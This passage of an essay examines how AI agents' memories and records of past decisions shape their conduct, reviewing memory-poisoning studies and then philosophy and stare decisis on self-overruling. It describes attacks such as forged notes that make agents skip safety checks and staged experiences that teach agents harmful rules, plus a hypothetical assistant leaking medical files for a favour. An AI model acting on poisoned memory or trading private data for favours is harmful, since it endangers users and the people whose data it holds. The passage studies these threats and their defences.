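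Wu tried something closer to choice blindness on 15 models. Each compared two answers, picked one and gave its reasons. Wu then calmly told it that it had picked the other, though its original choice and reasons were still there for it to read. Nine models accepted this at most 1.5 per cent of the time, but the other six did so in 4 to 33 per cent of cases. When Wu had the models give only their choice at first, four became significantly more likely to accept the false claim, and DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent. Six of the 15 almost never accepted it, with or without reasons.

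### False and missing entries in agent memory

False entries in an external memory can change what an agent does long after someone adds them. In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran 310 cases on each of 24 combinations of agent program, memory system and model. Harmful content stayed in memory in 84.2 per cent of cases and led to a harmful act in 50.3 per cent. Sometimes the agent had lost an important detail. For example, a payment arrangement that expires in June becomes a permanent rule if the agent stores it without the date.

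The researchers also asked the agents to repair their memories where harmful content had persisted. The agents succeeded in only 56.1 per cent of these cases, where success meant removing or neutralizing the content while preserving all the legitimate memories they needed. Success varied widely between memory systems, and discovering a forgery therefore does not ensure that an agent can repair it. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) found in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that agents designed to store and retrieve memories more aggressively were easier to exploit.

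In *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, Rahman and Kim (2026) studied notes falsely indicating that an agent had already carried out a safety check, such as confirming a purchase with the user. When the notes only implied this in ordinary language, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini skipped the check in 98 per cent of trials, and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B in 44 per cent. Rahman and Kim suggest that models that read better are more likely to pick up the implication, but three models are too few to establish a trend, and all three are now old. The agents had a false belief about what they had done, which a reliable log could correct, and they may still have cared about safety.

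*MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of tampering on six newer models. The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions on which tampering produced the wrong answer, counting only questions that the model had answered correctly both without a memory and with an untouched one. The last column gives the lowest rate that any of five defences achieved for DeepSeek.

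| What the researchers changed | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek, best defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote misleading content straight into memory | 20.4 | 90.6 | 31.7 | 30.3 |
| Replaced some real experiences with invented ones | 19.1 | 78.5 | 66.2 | 60.7 |
| Changed the contexts that experiences came from | 46.9 | 71.3 | 70.4 | 63.8 |
| Kept a misleading selection of experiences | 52.4 | 84.3 | 68.9 | 63.6 |
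| Changed the order of experiences | 37.1 | 95.1 | 56.8 | 21.4 |

The last three kinds of tampering require no false entries. Claude Sonnet 5 resisted invented experiences fairly well but was much more vulnerable to a misleading selection of real ones. The defences helped little, except against reordering. The researchers designed these cases to mislead, so the rates don't show how often such tampering would succeed in ordinary use.

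Restoring the missing experiences largely solved the selection problem. On the same questions, DeepSeek behaved properly 28.8 per cent of the time with the misleading selection and 96.2 per cent with the full set. For Claude, the figures were 47.6 and 93.7 per cent. Reordering affected these agents because of the way they built their memories from successive experiences. It would not affect an agent using the reason model, in which the order of a finished record makes no difference.

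### A true but staged record

Someone can also steer an agent by arranging the situations in which it acts, without altering its record. Every entry is then true, and the agent did make every decision recorded.

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *OEP*, showed that an ordinary user could tamper with the experience from which agents learn rules. The user supplied unusual problems with correct solutions that don't work elsewhere, and the agents turned these into general rules. Accuracy on ordinary mathematics problems fell from 91.4 to 40.3 per cent for a GPT-4o agent, and from 98.9 to 28.6 per cent for GPT-5.4 running on OpenClaw. The material wasn't entirely honest, because the user also exaggerated the dangers of ignoring the solutions.

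*Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents (2026)* describes a case in which a security program correctly identifies a real attack and learns too broad a rule from it. The program still blocks that attack, but it also refuses legitimate actions. Checking its record for false entries would not reveal the problem, because the attack it recorded was real.

On the evidential reading, an agent can protect itself by considering the circumstances of its past actions. Suppose a colleague sends the assistant five requests for documents that almost anyone would release, such as the canteen menu. The assistant would release each one 99 per cent of the time under the project principle and 95 per cent under the owner principle. The five releases should therefore raise her confidence in the project principle only from 50 to 55 per cent. If her record leaves out what the documents were, and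 she gives each release the same weight as Monday's, her confidence will rise to 99.6 per cent.

But the colleague can exploit any circumstance she doesn't record. If she approves almost any request late on a Friday because she is tired, he can send his requests then. Unless she records the time and knows how it affects her, she will mistake her tiredness for commitment to the project.

On the constitutive reading, staging is harder to object to than forgery. The releases are genuine, so the assistant can't complain that the record misrepresents her conduct. Her inference rule could exclude decisions made in situations that someone arranged, but this would exclude a great deal. Managers give new staff easy cases first, and researchers who ask people to display a small sign before a large one are also staging a record. The NAACP likewise chose which segregation cases to bring first, but its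 opponents could argue against it in every case, and the courts published their reasons. The assistant, by contrast, doesn't know that her colleague has a plan.

### What protections miss

Protecting a record usually means making changes to it visible or difficult. Four common methods detect different kinds of tampering, but none alone detects staging.

| Protection | What it can reveal | What it misses |
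|---|---|---|
| Append-only log | Later changes and deletions | Entries that were false from the start, selective retrieval, a changed inference rule |
| Recorded provenance | Entries from unauthorized writers | False entries from authorized writers, including the agent itself |
| Published reasons | Reasons that don't fit the facts or other decisions | Plausible reasons that someone invented afterwards |
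| Independent copies | Changes to one copy | Errors from before the copying, a changed inference rule |

In an append-only log, people can add entries but can't alter old ones unnoticed. If the assistant also numbers every request as it arrives, a missing refusal leaves a gap in the numbering. Rahman and Kim's version records safety checks automatically as they happen, and only the trusted part of the program can write to it. The agent may skip a check only if the log shows that the check has already happened. In their tests, this blocked every false note and never prevented a legitimate skip. The log protects only the decisions it covers, and it records what an agent did but not why. Even a perfect log would show that the assistant released the budget sheet, but not that she had misread the requester's name.

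Provenance records identify who wrote each entry, often with a cryptographic signature. As Rahman and Kim point out, a signature doesn't show that an entry is true. If an attacker takes over a component that is allowed to write to memory, the false entries it writes carry valid signatures. An agent that rewrites its own reasons to excuse itself is also an authorized writer, so its signatures are valid too. Provenance is more useful if it also includes which earlier entries each decision relied on, since the assistant could then trace the four releases that followed from a forged entry.

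Published reasons let other people check a decision against its facts and against other decisions. Wu's results suggest that such reasons also help some models recognize a false account of their own choices. But a convincing reason doesn't prove that a decision is genuine. Johansson and Hall's participants explained choices they hadn't made as confidently as their real ones.

Law reports, for example, are kept as independent copies, so a judge who wanted to alter an old decision would have to change it in every library that held it. The assistant could leave a copy of her record with a colleague, and anyone could compare the two. To detect a change in her inference rule, which the copy would not reveal, she could also keep a set of old requests with the answers the rule gave at the time, and test the current rule on them now and then. A different answer would show that the rule had changed,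 though not which version was better.

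## When past conduct should count and when to overrule it

An agent can have a complete and accurate record of its past conduct and still have no reason to repeat it. Courts officially have a reason to follow their past decisions. Hoyer (2026) notes that the US Supreme Court has at times described stare decisis as a policy judgment that, in most matters, settling the law is more important than settling it correctly.

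The case for following past decisions even when they seem wrong has four premises: like cases deserve like treatment, other people rely on the pattern, past decisions contain information, and a stable agent can carry out plans.

### Testing the four premises

If the assistant gives a document to one colleague and refuses it to another in the same circumstances, the second can complain of unfairness, even if neither knew how she had decided before. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such complaints don't justify repeating a mistake. A litigant who wins because of a court's error is lucky, and his luck is no reason to let the next one win too. The complaint is stronger when either answer would have been acceptable. If someone innocently buys stolen goods, the buyer and the original owner arguably have equally good claims, and legal systems differ on who keeps the goods. Once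 a court has favored one of them, it would be unfair to favor the other in the next such case.

A defender of precedent can reply that courts rarely know for certain which of two conflicting judgments is wrong. Suppose a correct decision is worth 10 points, and matching an earlier correct decision adds 4 for fairness. If the old and new judgments are equally likely to be right, following the old one is worth $0.5 \times 14 = 7$ points and departing from it is worth 5. If the new judgment is 60 per cent likely to be right and the old one 40 per cent, following is worth 5.6 and departing is worth 6. With these numbers, fairness decides the matter when the two judgments are equally reliable, but a moderate advantage in reliability outweighs it.

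A machine that keeps a separate memory for each user may grant one person's request and refuse another's only because their histories differ. A shared record would prevent this, but it would also spread each early mistake to everyone. The problem doesn't arise when a person makes choices about her own life, because nobody is treated worse if she takes the train on Monday and drives on Tuesday.

Expecting an agent to act as it did before doesn't by itself give anyone a right to that conduct. A company that orders stationery from a supplier in January may raise the supplier's hopes of another order, but the supplier has no right to one. According to the encyclopedia, expectations deserve protection only if the institution has an independent reason to follow its past decisions, or already has a practice of doing so. The practice can't justify itself, because the institution could announce that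 it was ending. Courts have such a practice, and people write contracts and wills with it in mind. A machine's users may also organize their work around how it handled earlier requests, but their claim is weaker if the developer has warned them that its behaviour will change. Reliance gives a lone person no reason to follow past conduct if nobody depends on them.

Past decisions can also be evidence of the right answer. How good the evidence is depends on who decided, what they knew and how much time they had. Suppose the assistant's past decisions were right 70 per cent of the time, and her present judgment, after more thought, is right 80 per cent of the time. Assume also that there are only two possible answers and that her errors are independent. If one past decision conflicts with her present judgment, the probability that she is right now is

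$\dfrac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 0.63$.

If two independent past decisions conflict with it, the probability falls to 42 per cent, and she should follow them. If she copied the second from the first, the probability stays at 63 per cent.

This works the same way for courts, people and machines, though the numbers differ. Opposing lawyers have usually argued over a court's past decisions, whereas a machine's past decisions may come from an older, less capable model. A person's past judgments deserve no extra weight as evidence just because they are hers. Salamon and Rayhawk suggest taking the opinions of one's equals as seriously as those of one's "ten-minutes-past self".

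Plans provide a different reason to follow past conduct. If the assistant starts arranging the archive by project on Monday and then keeps changing systems, she will never finish, even if every system is good and nobody else cares which she uses. The same is true of a machine whose work extends over many sessions. But Monday's plan covers only the archive, so it gives her no reason to decide a request for a document as she did last month. In law, stability mostly helps people other than the courts to plan, because they can predict what the courts will do. According to the encyclopedia, this benefit has to be weighed against how bad the law is.

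If nobody else relied on the record, the argument from reliance does not apply. The argument from like treatment still applies if the decisions affected other people, as does the argument from planning for unfinished projects. Past decisions remain evidence only as long as the agent has nothing better. A lone agent with good grounds to think a past decision was wrong therefore has little reason to repeat it.

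### Observing oneself and deciding

Without these considerations, the agent's having done the same thing before is not in itself a reason to do it again. Salamon and Rayhawk mention, but don't recommend, one way to take this seriously. A person could imagine she had just inherited her life from someone else, and ignore "sunk words" as she would ignore sunk costs. This would free her from opinions she once expressed, but not from her promises, because someone who inherits an estate also has to settle its debts.

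The philosopher Richard Moran raises a deeper objection in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). When someone asks herself whether she believes it will rain, she normally thinks about the weather, not her own behaviour. Likewise, if a colleague asks the assistant whether she wants to release the salary file, she should consider the reasons for and against releasing it. If she instead checks her logs and reports that she usually releases such files, she has predicted her behaviour as she might predict someone else's, and she still has to decide.

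Moran uses an example from Jean-Paul Sartre's *Being and Nothingness* (1943). A gambler has sincerely resolved to stop. When he comes near the gaming table, he relies on his resolution to hold him back and finds that it can't, because he is free to abandon it and has to make it again. If he treats the resolution as a fact about himself that will keep him away, he is avoiding the decision. His past gambling doesn't settle what he will do tonight either, because he is equally free to stop.

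Moran's objection applies fully to an agent that only counts its past acts. It has less force against one that reads its stated reasons, because an assistant that finds a note saying urgency outweighed confidentiality can ask whether it really does. An agent that draws all its principles from its record can't ask this, because it has nothing else to deliberate with.

Past conduct can also be a poor guide to values that an agent is still acquiring. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, discusses *aspiration*, the effort to come to value something one doesn't yet fully value. Suppose the assistant has never thought much about privacy but is trying to learn to care about it. Her record is made up of careless releases and a few clumsy attempts to do better. An inference rule that fits this record will probably yield the values she is trying to leave behind.

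Callard starts from a dilemma she adapts from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If the assistant's new value follows from values she already has, she is only working out what she was already committed to. If it has no rational connection to them, the change happens to her and is not something she does. Checking her existing values for coherence doesn't solve the problem, because she may conclude that she ought to value privacy and still not value it.

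According to Callard, the assistant's present desires and efforts succeed or fail by the values of the person she is trying to become. She understands those values only partly at first and better as she goes on. Her present desires can cause the change, so the future doesn't have to cause the past.

In the pure loop, by contrast, earlier choices set the standard for later ones. Callard's alternative is hard to apply because the later self doesn't exist yet, and the same clumsy attempts could lead to several different selves. The assistant might come to care about privacy or might merely become good at following procedures. Callard accepts that parents, teachers and others help aspirants. Such people may be able to show the assistant what caring about privacy involves, which she can't learn from her record.

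### Commitments that carry over

The philosopher Michael Bratman's *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* (2018) offers the gambler a partial answer. Bratman argues that people who make plans typically care about governing their own lives over time, and that this can give them a reason to carry out what they earlier intended. The gambler is free to reopen the question, but reopening it whenever he passes a casino would defeat an aim he still has. According to Callard, Bratman also argues that when a person's values leave several pursuits equally good, committing to one can settle what she should do afterwards.

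On Bratman's argument, a past decision counts only if it belongs to a plan or policy and the agent still cares about governing itself over time. The assistant has a reason to finish arranging the archive by project, because that work is part of a plan. Monday's release of the budget sheet was a single decision outside any plan, so the argument gives her no reason to repeat it.

In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Christine Korsgaard argues that people make themselves into unified agents by acting on principles they are prepared to apply to every relevantly similar case. If the assistant "decides" to write to owners but would drop the idea at the first contrary impulse, she hasn't decided anything, because one impulse has merely replaced another. Even a single real decision commits her to acting the same way next time unless she finds a good reason not to. On this view, her commitment comes from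 the principle she acted on rather than the mere fact that she acted, so clicking the wrong button commits her to nothing.

J. David Velleman disagrees more directly with Moran. According to *Practical Reflection* (1989), people want to understand what they are doing, so they tend to do what would make sense to them given what they know about themselves. If the assistant thinks of herself as careful, checking with an owner makes more sense to her than not checking. Her knowledge of her past conduct is then part of her deliberation, because expecting to check makes her more likely to do it.

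But bad conduct can also make sense. A habitual thief may find another theft easier to understand than sudden honesty. Velleman holds that the wish to make sense to oneself and others tends to favour morality but doesn't guarantee it. An agent whose early record is bad therefore needs something stronger than this tendency to steer it toward morality.

### Fitting the past and justifying it

Monday's release fits 148 sensible principles. In *Law's Empire* (1986), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposes a way to choose among such candidates. He argues that judges should decide cases with *integrity*, treating the law as if it expressed a single coherent set of principles. An interpretation has to fit past decisions well enough to count as an interpretation of them. If several do, the judge should choose the one that provides the best moral justification for the law as a whole. Dworkin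 compares this to a novel that several people write in turn, where each author has to continue from the existing chapters and make the novel as good as it can be.

Integrity allows a judge to treat some past decisions as mistakes if they conflict with the best justification of the rest. Lamond (2006), in *Notes to Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, explains that a decision without a convincing rationale lacks what Dworkin calls "gravitational force", so it doesn't support similar results in other cases.

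John Rawls described a related method, *reflective equilibrium*, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person compares her judgments about particular cases with general principles, and revises whichever she finds less convincing until they support each other. If a principle would require her to release the salary file, for example, she may give up the principle or change her mind about the file. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that courts do something similar when they look for the principles behind a line of cases, but they can revise few or none of the decided cases. The principles therefore have to fit nearly all of them.

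Neither method can work from the record alone. Two principles may fit the assistant's decisions equally well, and the decisions can't show which is morally better. Reflective equilibrium requires judgments that she is willing to trust, and her acts may not express any. Rawls begins with considered judgments, which people make when they are calm and informed and have no personal stake in the answer. Even if her record describes the circumstances of each decision, she needs a reason from outside the record to put more trust in judgments made under Rawls's conditions.

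Coherence can't replace this outside standard. An assistant whose early decisions favoured sharing could revise her few refusals until all her decisions supported sharing, while another who began by refusing could arrive at equally coherent principles that favour secrecy.

### How courts overrule

Courts that overrule a past decision have to explain why it was wrong, and that explanation is usually not enough. Many appeal courts require the decision to be "clearly" or "plainly" wrong, according to the encyclopedia. An overruling normally applies to the past as well as the future.

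A court also needs the authority to overrule. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) formalizes the rules for this. A higher court can always overrule a lower one, but a court can overrule itself only if its own decisions don't bind it. In the paper's model, a court with this power overrules a relevant precedent simply by deciding a later case the other way. This rule would be dangerous for the assistant, because it would overrule a principle every time it failed to follow it.

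The US Supreme Court can overrule its own decisions but seldom does. About 1 per cent of the cases it decided over 20 recent terms overruled an earlier decision, according to the Pew Research Center's *How often does the Supreme Court overturn its own decisions?* (2026). The Congressional Research Service calls the factors the Court considers "prudential and pragmatic" because they concern how keeping or overruling a decision would benefit or harm society.

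Four of these factors appear in the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). The case concerned *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that let Congress protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal without cause. Six justices agreed that the protection was unconstitutional, and the Court overruled whatever remained of the 1935 decision. The majority and the dissent disagreed about nearly every factor.

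| Factor | Majority | Dissent or critics |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of reasoning | The old decision depended on an artificial distinction between executive and "quasi-legislative" powers | The decision was not wrong |
| Consistency with other cases | The Court had applied it only once, in 1958, and had since undermined it | The Court had approved its approach again in 1988 |
| Workability | Lower courts couldn't agree on which agencies it protected | The standard was known, workable and predictable |
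| Reliance | Congress had no legitimate interest in relying on it to take power | Congress had designed dozens of agencies around it |

The dissenting justices added that even if the old decision was wrong, courts should usually keep some wrong decisions for stability. Chemerinsky's *A President Unbound* (2026) likewise criticizes the majority for giving little, if any, weight to precedent.

The size of the error also mattered in the Court's 2022 decision to overrule *Roe v. Wade*, which had established a right to abortion. SCOTUSblog reports that Justice Samuel Alito compared *Roe* with *Plessy v. Ferguson* and called *Roe* "egregiously wrong". A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy argues that much of the dispute depended on how bad people thought *Roe* was. *Slaughter* supports this argument, since the justices' views of the four factors mostly followed their views of the old decision.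 Johnson quotes Justice Brett Kavanaugh's remark that the Court has no "consistent methodology or roadmap" for applying stare decisis in constitutional cases.

The majority in *Slaughter* also repeated that precedent is weakest in constitutional cases, because only the Court can readily correct its own mistakes there. Congress can amend a statute that the Court has misread. By the same reasoning, an agent whose supervisor regularly corrects its principles has less need to overrule itself than one that works alone.

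### When an agent may overrule itself

Forsythe, in *Stare Decisis, Workability, and Roe v. Wade*, reduces overruling to three questions: whether the old decision was an error, how serious the error is, and what it would cost to fix. A simple calculation can combine them. Suppose that either the assistant's present judgment or her old decision is right, but not both, and let $p$ be the probability that it is her present judgment. The old decision would settle $n$ future requests, and deciding each one correctly is worth $g$ points more than deciding it wrongly. Overruling costs $L$ points, which include losses to people who legitimately relied on the old decision, unfairness to those it has already affected, and disruption to her own plans. Following the old decision is worth $(1-p)ng$ and overruling it is worth $png - L$, so she should overrule if

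$(2p - 1)\,n\,g > L$.

With $p = 0.63$, 20 future requests and 1 point for each, the left side is about 5. She should overrule if the change would lose 3 points, but not if it would lose 8. If it would lose nothing, she should overrule whenever $p$ is above one half, and the old decision then counts only as evidence. For a machine with many users, both sides of the inequality are larger, because one decision may affect thousands of requests and thousands of people may rely on it. Advance notice can reduce $L$ by giving people time to adjust.

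The result is only as good as the agent's estimate of $p$, and an agent that wants to be rid of a decision can easily convince itself that the decision was wrong. It therefore needs to meet several conditions:

- **An independent standard.** The grounds for overruling must not derive from the decision in question, or from later decisions that relied on it.
- **A better position to judge.** The agent needs new facts, more time or relief from some earlier pressure. Sartre's gambler also disagrees with his past resolution when he reaches the table, but temptation has put him in a worse position to judge.
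- **Benefits that outweigh legitimate reliance.** The inequality has to hold after the agent has considered what other people would lose.
- **General and public reasons.** The agent should record why it is overruling the decision, keep the old entry, and apply the same reasons to other decisions, including ones it would prefer to keep. Otherwise overruling is hard to tell apart from tampering.
- **Review of what followed.** Later decisions that only copied the old one lose their support along with it.

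An agent in the pure loop may be able to meet all of these except the need for an independent standard. Let $e$ be the entry it wants to examine and $D(e)$ the later entries that depended on it. The nearest thing to an independent standard is

$I\big(R \setminus (\{e\} \cup D(e))\big)$,

the principles that the inference rule returns from the rest of the record. If these condemn $e$, the agent has some grounds for overruling it. If nothing is left of the record, it has none.

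### A record that began with a bad act

Suppose the assistant's first decision was to give a manager an employee's medical notes. She knew he wanted an excuse to dismiss the employee, but he had promised her a good performance review. She wrote down only that a manager needed the file. Over the next year she gave managers 40 more confidential files, each time because she looked up that first decision and followed it.

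If she infers her principles only from her past conduct, her principle is that managers get the files they need, and by that principle the first release was right. To judge that release independently, she has to remove it and the 40 entries that depended on it, which leaves her with an empty record and no standard to judge by. She then has nothing to correct on the constitutive reading, where her conduct determines her values, but on the evidential reading, where her conduct is only evidence of her values, she may have violated values that her record can't reveal.

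Suppose the record also contains six requests from outside companies for employees' personal details. No manager was involved, so the first decision didn't apply, and she refused each time. These six refusals would remain after she removed the others. They fit the principle that people should control information about themselves, which implies that the first release was wrong. But they fit equally well the principle that outsiders get nothing, which doesn't imply that. Dworkin would have her choose the principle with the better moral justification, and to judge which one that is, she again needs a standard from outside the record.

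A reason to overrule her past conduct could come from a law on medical privacy, a complaint from the employee, or her own conviction that it is wrong to harm someone in return for a favour. A language model might have a similar disposition from training. Any of these could be wrong. If company policy had required her to give managers whatever they asked for, she would have to be willing to question the policy too.

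Suppose she does have such a standard, and that judgments she bases on it are right 80 per cent of the time. She made the first decision to get a good review and would have made it whether or not it was right, so it is no evidence against her present judgment, and $p$ stays at 0.8. If she expects 40 similar requests next year, each worth 1 point, the expected benefit of overruling is $0.6 \times 40 = 24$ points. But if she treated the 40 later releases as independent decisions, each 70 per cent reliable, she would put the probability that her present judgment is right at less than one in a hundred trillion. She would then never overrule the first decision, however small the drawbacks of doing so.

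The managers may object that they have come to rely on quick access. The assistant could refuse to count their interest in files they should never have had, just as the majority in *Slaughter* refused to count Congress's reliance on power that the majority believed the Constitution gave to someone else. Others may have relied on her innocently, such as a payroll clerk who needs one of the files by Friday to pay people on time. She could arrange for the clerk to get only the necessary figures, and apply her new principle to everyone else at once.

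Overruling the first decision doesn't give the employee his privacy back. He may also have lost his job, and she may owe him an admission of what she did. She should keep the entry and mark it as overruled. It no longer gives her a reason to release anything, but deleting it would make it harder for him to prove what happened, and she would lose evidence of how she behaved when a manager offered her a favour.
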